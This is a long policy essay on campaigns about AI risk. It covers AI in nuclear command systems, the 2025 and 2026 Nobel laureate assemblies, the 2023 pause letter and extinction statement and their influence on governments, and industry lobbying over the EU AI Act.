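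The way an adviser presents options also affects the decision. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe experiments in which many people chose not to launch when that was a listed option. When it was not listed, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. An AI system that drafts a list of strikes could therefore influence the decision without any authority to launch.

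Leaders may also trust AI advice too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine reports and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, adds that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the apparent authority of objective analysis.

An incident during the 2026 war with Iran gives this concern some support. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war.

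People were involved at every stage of that incident, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented it. AI's role is less clear. CNN did not explain how the analyst had used AI, and Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts existed long before it. She thought AI made it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where their information came from.

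Simulations provide weaker evidence. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a set of war games between AI models in which the designer included random accidents. The accidents could only make a player's move more aggressive and occurred only once a game had reached the nuclear level. Results from such games cannot show how often AI would escalate a real crisis.

### Which uses of AI are dangerous

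Lin thinks many uses of AI in the nuclear forces are harmless or would strengthen human control, and a few are potentially catastrophic. His checklist has six conditions that make a use safer, including low stakes, time for a person to review the output, and a way to switch the AI off without stopping everything else. In his tentative assessment, day-to-day management of the forces, including maintenance, meets all six conditions, while deciding whether to use the weapons meets at most one.

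Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a suicidal retaliation, but it cannot count on a machine to hesitate. That lack of hesitation would also make a false alarm harder to stop. But governments that promise to keep humans in control give up a possible advantage in deterrence, and some may be tempted to break the promise.

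Other critics object to the campaigners' emphasis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. It overstates the role of this fear in the Doomsday Clock's move to 85 seconds to midnight, which the Bulletin blamed mainly on great-power rivalry. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accuses the technology world of ignoring the ship incident while imagining other catastrophes. This is a fair complaint about films in which machines take over the launch, but not about Slovic and Lin, who write about mistakes people make with AI's help.

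### The assemblies in Chicago and Rome

About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross had the idea for the meeting. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the hosts were the Bulletin, Pugwash, Outrider and the university's Existential Risk Lab. The discussions were off the record, and AI was one of several topics.

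A larger assembly met a year later at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo and presented its declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July 2026. The Chicago group had initiated the assembly with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors that won the Peace Prize in 1985. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical in May calling for controls on AI.

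The table compares the main requests in the Nobel Laureate Assembly's 2025 declaration and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's 2026 declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold*.

| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of nuclear weapons | "Meaningful and enhanced human control"; at least two people in any decision to use them | No automated final decision to launch; a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI |
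| Time to decide | More time to check information and consider a response | More time, lower alert levels and a move away from launching on warning of an attack |
| Arsenals | Talks on a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty | Talks on eliminating nuclear weapons within an agreed period |
| AI companies | No specific request | Publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability for following them; help bring about a coordinated slowdown |

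The Rome participants also wanted a ban on fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, unless people could monitor and stop the process. They adopted much of what the AI groups wanted, whereas a year earlier the Chicago signers had treated AI mainly as another danger to nuclear stability.

The Rome demands are broader than the Chicago ones, but they omit the Chicago proposal to require two people to authorise a nuclear launch. That proposal would change practice in the United States, where the president alone can order a launch. The treaty proposed in Rome is weaker because it depends on the word "reckless", which the drafters left undefined, so a government could sign it and then claim that its own systems are not reckless. Lin's checklist would be a better starting point because it at least separates maintenance software from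 software that recommends targets.

Participants also disagreed about how to respond to the danger. In IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), board chair Ruth Mitchell argued that the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed", so governments must eliminate the weapons. If she is right, the proposed treaty comes too late. But abolition would take decades even if the nuclear powers wanted it, and limits on AI could reduce the risk in the meantime.

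### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, which is how Chatham House describes it. A president who sees the world only through screens that AI controls could still make the final choice. Lin uses almost the same example to show how little "in the loop" means without a definition.

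Two years later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the same week as the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Meanwhile, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules.

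Both understandings match the campaigners' simplest demand, that a machine should not make the final decision. They leave out nearly everything else the laureates asked for, including more time to decide and a treaty. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association and spoke in Rome, calls human involvement necessary but insufficient. He wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and he wants independent auditors to check their safeguards.

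There is some evidence that experts influenced the 2024 statement. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* credits "track-two" dialogues, or unofficial talks, between American and Chinese AI specialists. This is plausible for China, which had not made such a commitment before. The United States had already promised human involvement in 2022, in its nuclear policy review, and its diplomats had pressed China to match it. The two governments had also held official talks on AI in May 2024, so the experts were at most one influence among several, and public campaigns probably mattered less.

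The evidence that campaigners influenced the 2026 understanding is weaker. In September Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems, and the Rome declaration was only four months old. But the ship incident had given both leaders a strong reason of their own to act, and Bessent presented the result as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Without testimony from officials or a drafting history, the understanding's similarity to the campaigners' demands does little to show that they influenced it.

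### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Campaigners often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that the organisation's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, said in Rome that humanity was again at a "historic crossroads". The comparison is strongest as a description of an arms race. In both cases, some of the people who built the technology warned about it early, and governments feared that restraint would let a rival get ahead. Bessent made that argument about AI in the same interview, saying that keeping American companies ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Franck committee had warned in 1945 that the American lead in nuclear weapons would not last.

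The comparison is less useful as a guide to regulation. Governments owned the bomb from the start, and the scientists who built it worked for them. Private companies develop the leading AI models and sell them to the public, so a government that wants to slow AI development must restrain businesses with customers, investors and lobbyists. This may explain why the Rome participants addressed companies directly, which the atomic scientists had little reason to do.

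A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and leave physical traces. An AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. The nearest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chips needed to train the largest models, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. Chips are a weaker point of control because they have many civilian uses and China is building its own. Restricting chips also does little to stop someone from running a model that already exists.

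AI agreements are also harder to verify than nuclear ones. Satellites can count missile silos, and instruments can detect nuclear tests from far away, which helped make the test ban of 1963 possible. Large data centres are also visible, but inspectors would have to learn what the computers inside were doing. Checking the software in a nuclear command system would be harder still, since no country wants to show a rival how it would order a launch. Lin considers verifiable agreements on such software unlikely, partly because Russia and Western countries do not agree on what counts as AI. He suggests limiting weapons that leave leaders less time to decide, such as anti-satellite weapons and submarine missiles that fly on low, fast trajectories. Leaders with more time would have less reason to rely on AI, and rivals could watch for tests of these weapons without inspecting each other's computers.

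## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

FLI's campaigns on weapons had asked governments to restrain themselves, but in March 2023 it published an open letter calling on private companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction, which asked for no particular policy. No company paused, but by the end of the year the United States had an executive order on frontier models, and Britain had held an international summit on them and opened an institute to test them.

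| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | CAIS |
| Date on the text | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Request | A halt of at least six months, and new regulation | No specific policy |
| Signatures | 31,810 on FLI's website | More than 350 at publication |
| Prominent signers | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
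| Prominent absentees | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Musk, Wozniak, Meta's leaders |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) criticised an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every major developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check compliance. Other AI research could continue.

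The letter also called for measures that would outlast the pause, including a regulator for AI, official tracking of powerful systems and large computing centres, watermarks on AI-generated content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments later adopted versions of several of these, so the list is more useful than the pause for tracing the letter's influence.

The letter's limit was vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but FLI did not propose a number.

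FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Other signers first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. The letter reached social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added names to it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among the false signers. Aguirre confirmed to Pirate Wires that a signature from Bill Gates was also fake. FLI removed these names, stopped displaying new ones until it had checked them, and contacted prominent signers directly.

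The number of signatures is uncertain. FLI's page shows 31,810, while Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months. The difference may be names that FLI never verified. Even after tightening its checks, FLI guaranteed only that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The total is therefore little evidence of expert opinion, and the letter's authority came from the few hundred people FLI had approached itself.

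The pause letter's signatories included Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin and some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later explained that he had refused to sign because a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China, and someone to monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and many more people would be able to build powerful systems when it ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused because he considered six months far too short. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether, if necessary by bombing data centres that broke the ban.

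### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 signers gave interviews.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer admitted to not having read it all. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears but worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and the power of a few companies.

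They all believed that AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that a thousand signatures would change nothing, but that regulators could make a difference. James Koppel, one of the few who mainly feared extinction, was willing to do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk more seriously.

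The sample was small, and three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not contribute. It also provides no evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later. But it helps in judging later statements by FLI's leaders and allies. In June, according to Fortune (2023), Musk said he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause. In September Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. Both men had a reason to claim low expectations after the pause had failed, but the signers had given the students much the same account in April and May.

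The study also suggests that signatures on a long open letter are a poor guide to what the signers believe. Many people signed the pause letter because they thought it would do more good than harm, so the number of signatures greatly overstated how many experts feared losing control of civilisation.

### The extinction statement

CAIS avoided this difficulty by keeping its statement to 22 words. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a longer text could bury the message and give people small details to object to. He hoped that others would then think about policies. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe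 dangers, and that it wanted to publicise how many experts shared that concern.

CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers on the day of publication, including the heads of the three leading labs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Gates signed the statement, although both had criticised the pause. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google and could speak more freely. Other signers included an American congressman, a former president of Estonia, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. CAIS pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

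Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The one-sentence extinction statement had even less nuance, but it did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that company leaders signed it because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. Hassabis later gave a different reason. He wanted credible people to contradict those who claimed there was no risk, although he would have liked a line about AI's benefits.

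The signatures are good evidence that leading AI developers were willing to publicly acknowledge a risk of extinction, but not that they would accept any particular rule, because nobody had asked them to. The statement was easy to quote because it was broad, and politicians soon began quoting it.

### No pause

Developers carried on after the letter, and some sped up. Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun, noting that OpenAI had kept releasing new models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI. In May, Altman told a Senate hearing under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. For one company, this came close to what the letter had asked for, but Altman did not promise to wait, nobody could check, and OpenAI may have been following its own schedule anyway.

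Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no executive could stop alone. FLI had foreseen this problem and hoped that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. It had also argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. But it admitted that its wider proposals for regulation would take longer than six months, so even a successful pause would probably have ended before the new rules were ready.

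By September Aguirre was describing the British summit planned for November as the best chance of "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called this a subtle reframing of his original goal. Axios judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because their letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

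### The Senate hearings

FLI made a stronger claim in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It then listed later events, including congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law. These events did follow the letter, but that does not establish that the letter caused any of them.

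A few documented links connect the letter to the first Senate hearing, on 16 May. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the three witnesses, had signed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, also put a memorandum from FLI into the record (p. 1,459). It takes up three pages, whereas a report from another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200. FLI had access to the committee, but so did many others, and Altman, another witness, had more. PBS reported that he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before.

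The senators gave a different reason for holding the hearing. Blumenthal opened it by playing a fake recording of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. His Republican colleague Josh Hawley said they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". In his opening remarks, Blumenthal discussed disinformation, discrimination and fraud, and called mass unemployment perhaps his biggest nightmare, but he did not mention extinction.

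By the second of these hearings, on 25 July, Blumenthal's emphasis had changed. The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the CAIS statement. In the record of that hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and added that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned it. He did not name the CAIS statement, but its signers are the most obvious candidates. He now wanted an agency to license high-risk AI development and to research ways of stopping a system that had escaped control.

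The statement therefore probably affected what senators discussed, though ChatGPT had first drawn their interest to AI. The hearings did not produce a law, and Marcus complained in September that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Congress has still not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models.

### The executive order

The White House called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, and in July seven companies made voluntary promises about testing and security. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", and Aguirre thought them "not nearly up to the task". On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that went further. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing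 clusters had to report them, and officials had to prepare guidance on watermarking.

These provisions resemble the pause letter's demands for tracking powerful systems and for watermarks, but other researchers had also proposed monitoring computing power. The 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had already called for watermarking, according to its authors, who rejected FLI's letter. The order did not cite either 2023 text, and the administration had been negotiating with the companies for months, so it is uncertain how much the two texts influenced the order.

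President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. His administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up days after signing the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Bletchley and Brussels

The links are clearer in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement. On 26 October he quoted the CAIS sentence in full in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute, making it part of the public justification for a government decision.

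The CAIS statement was probably not the origin of that decision. The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had promised £100 million in April, a month before the statement. Sunak had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and the official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the same day as the statement, noted that both Downing Street and a White House document had already raised the risk of extinction. The three executives then signed the statement, so it is hard to separate CAIS's influence on Sunak from theirs.

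There is less reason to credit the pause letter with the UK's AI summit. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and called for a global summit. Sunak's government may have had the same idea independently.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction or a pause, and it created no legal duties. Of the stages of influence, the campaigners had reached the agenda and perhaps the wording, but not a binding rule on companies.

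Much of what Britain started has continued. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and was still testing frontier models in late 2026. Bengio chaired an international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and a second edition appeared in February 2026. Further summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, although the later hosts gave more weight to investment and economic benefits than to catastrophic risk.

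The CAIS statement clearly reached the European Commission, but it led to little there. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted it in her annual address on 13 September 2023 and attributed it to leading developers and experts. She then proposed an international panel to assess AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but many others had suggested one, and there is no evidence that her speech was decisive. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, so neither the pause letter nor the statement can have prompted it.

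ChatGPT is the best explanation for why so many governments took up AI in 2023, but it explains less fully why some of them concentrated on catastrophic risks from future models. Most people who tried it were more likely to think of homework, jobs or false information than of extinction. Public warnings from scientists and company leaders are a better explanation for that focus, and the pause letter and the extinction statement gathered those warnings into a form that a minister could cite. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who signed the pause letter, told Analytics India Magazine that it had become acceptable for politicians to discuss AI's harms. He had an interest in thinking so, but Blumenthal's change of subject between May and July supports his view.

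### Present harms against future ones

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Within days of the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that FLI had steered the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They said it had ignored harms including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the far future. They wanted to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

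The charge that the letter ignored all these harms goes too far. Its signers did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more precise criticism in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right subjects, but thought that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each:

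- FLI warned of floods of propaganda, while people were already relying on AI output that was wrong. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles that it drafted with an automated tool.
- FLI warned that AI might take all jobs, while companies were already using artists' work without payment and paying people less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text.
- FLI warned of losing control of civilisation, while hackers could already trick chatbots into revealing confidential information.

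Lazar and colleagues raised similar objections to the CAIS statement. They argued that a person using AI to do harm would be a danger long before an AI system acting alone. They also argued that company leaders who had signed the statement should shut down their data centres if they thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the leaders thought the danger was further off, the critics said, harms that were already happening should come first.

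A signer could reasonably answer that some dangers need preparation years in advance. Hendrycks compared AI to pandemics, which few people had worried about before Covid. Tegmark told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention. FLI pointed to its support for the EU's AI law and for American action against misleading claims about AI. In October 2023, FLI and Encode, then called Encode Justice, published a joint letter proposing three American policies to address both short-term and long-term harms.

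Much of this dispute depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Neither side had tested that in 2023, and experiments on public opinion came later. The government measures provide mixed evidence. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models, so fear of extinction had not displaced the other subjects. The Bletchley summit fits the critics' account better. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, described it as "aimed specifically at frontier AI", a focus that left less room for the systems that employers, police forces and welfare offices were already using.

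The critics' doubts about AI's capabilities have held up less well than their concern for present harms. Models have improved so much since 2023 that it is no longer reasonable to call highly capable AI a fantasy. Kapoor and Narayanan were more accurate in predicting that containment would be difficult because models would become cheap and easy to distribute. They have since broadened their position and, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), now treat AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, which can have an enormous impact without being a separate species.

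### Advertising and rivals

Kapoor and Narayanan also accused FLI of "criti-hype", criticism that helps sell a product by exaggerating its power. An editorial on the AI Now Institute's website applied a similar argument to warnings of extinction. It argued that if governments believe AI will be all-powerful, they will compete to have it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

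FLI replied that the leading labs themselves aimed to build AI that could match people at almost any task, and that many prominent scientists thought this possible, though it conceded that they might all be wrong. The criticism does not show that the warnings were false, since a true warning can also be good publicity. But it does identify a real danger for campaigners, which is that a government that expects AI to be like the atom bomb may keep building it. Hawley raised that comparison in May, when he wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

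Critics also said the two texts served particular companies. Spinellis observed in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ban on models stronger than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. Musk, an early FLI donor, added to the suspicion because he had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter. Tegmark replied that Musk had played no part in drafting it. Bengio and Russell, who advised on the text, were university professors and had much less to gain from slowing OpenAI. Musk's own motives are still open to doubt, and his signature gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the other signatories.

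Critics complained that the CAIS statement would help OpenAI and the other leading companies. Lazar and colleagues argued that executives who asked for regulation of future AI were proposing rules that would "further cement their power". Large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than new ones. Altman had asked the Senate in May for an agency to license the most powerful models, which made the suspicion reasonable. But many of the other signers were academics with no company to protect, and the statement contained no rule that could favour anyone. How the companies responded to specific bills is better evidence of what they wanted than their executives' signatures on a statement that did not commit them to anything.

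## Lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The first draft largely excluded these models. FLI and several European rights groups campaigned to have them covered. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were publicly calling for regulation, but their companies lobbied to keep their own duties light.

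### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. It would have banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. The approach was modelled on the EU's product-safety laws, under which a manufacturer checks that a product is safe for its intended purpose before selling it.

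A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since it can write advertisements, sort job applications and answer medical questions. A company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had to meet the requirements itself, although OpenAI had trained the model and knew far more about its faults. The Mozilla Foundation complained that the draft effectively exempted the original developers from several requirements. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared fitting such models into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole.

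The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt EU laws. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed adding an article on general-purpose AI to the Act. The proposal put the subject on the agenda but confirmed that developers would have no duties merely for selling such a system.

### What FLI asked for

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021. According to NEWS.am's summary of a late-2022 Politico article, the team had three members and was led by Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), FLI described its aim for the Act as regulating general-purpose models.

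The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, addressed general-purpose systems first. Two months later, the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed wording for four articles. It would require developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and security, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, and pass an assessment involving an outside body before release.

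The paper did not mention extinction. It argued that a flaw in one model, such as GPT-3's bias against Muslims, could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms should not be responsible for the faults of American models. These arguments also appealed to rights groups. In Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), ten organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, supported placing duties on developers.

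In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to settle the details later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before, too late to explain the Council's change of position. But ChatGPT did influence the Parliament, which in June 2023 voted for separate duties on "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) welcomed these duties but called for them to cover all general-purpose systems, and for developers to check what their customers were doing with the models.

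The table compares FLI's demands with the successive texts.

| Subject | FLI, 2022–23 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that might serve high-risk uses | Mainly foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Assessment | By an outside body | By the developer | By the developer, with independent experts | By the developer, for the most powerful models |
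| Exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses | No | Yes | No | No |
| Checks on customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supervision | A new EU agency | National authorities | National authorities and a new AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission |

### The American companies

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in June 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that in September the company sent them a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The Parliament's final text omitted that amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had commented at officials' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

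Microsoft and Google also wanted the main duties to fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, documents their requests in *Byte by byte* (2023), using papers it obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove the Parliament's references to independent experts. The US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Meta submitted a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

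By October 2023 negotiators were considering stricter duties for a top tier of "very capable" models. In a paper dated four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft recommended rules for only the most capable models. The timing suggests that Microsoft had inside information. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The most serious threat to the rules on AI models came from two European start-ups. Mistral AI in Paris was a few months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. In office he had said, "we need more regulation." He now argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prevent European companies from building large language models.

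Aleph Alpha, a German company, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its lobbying papers argued for regulating applications but not models, and the German government adopted this position. In France, Stanislas Polu, a founder of another company, dined with President Macron and representatives of Mistral. Polu later wrote that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

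In November France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe reported that developers would publish technical data sheets on their models and that the governments wanted some leeway on sanctions. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance. The Future of Life Institute responded in *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes were "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation".

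The two sides reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across society. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Fortune, 2025). Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

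Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the developers, because it dropped most of the Parliament's binding obligations and only GPT-4 then exceeded the threshold. Mistral's chief executive found the law "perfectly manageable". But the three governments had wanted no binding duties on foundation models, and the law still imposed some. The threshold has also become more important as developers have used more computing power.

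### Budgets and meetings

Technology companies and their associations spent about €97 million on lobbying the EU in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. By 2025 they were spending €151 million a year, including €10 million from Meta, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). By comparison, FLI spent $16.3 million on all its work worldwide in 2023. The industry had 699 full-time lobbyists in Brussels in 2023 and 890 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

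Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl compiled these totals from the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare their own spending. The totals cover all digital policy, so they overstate what companies spent on the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández reports a lower figure for 2026, €73 million, which covers only large technology companies.

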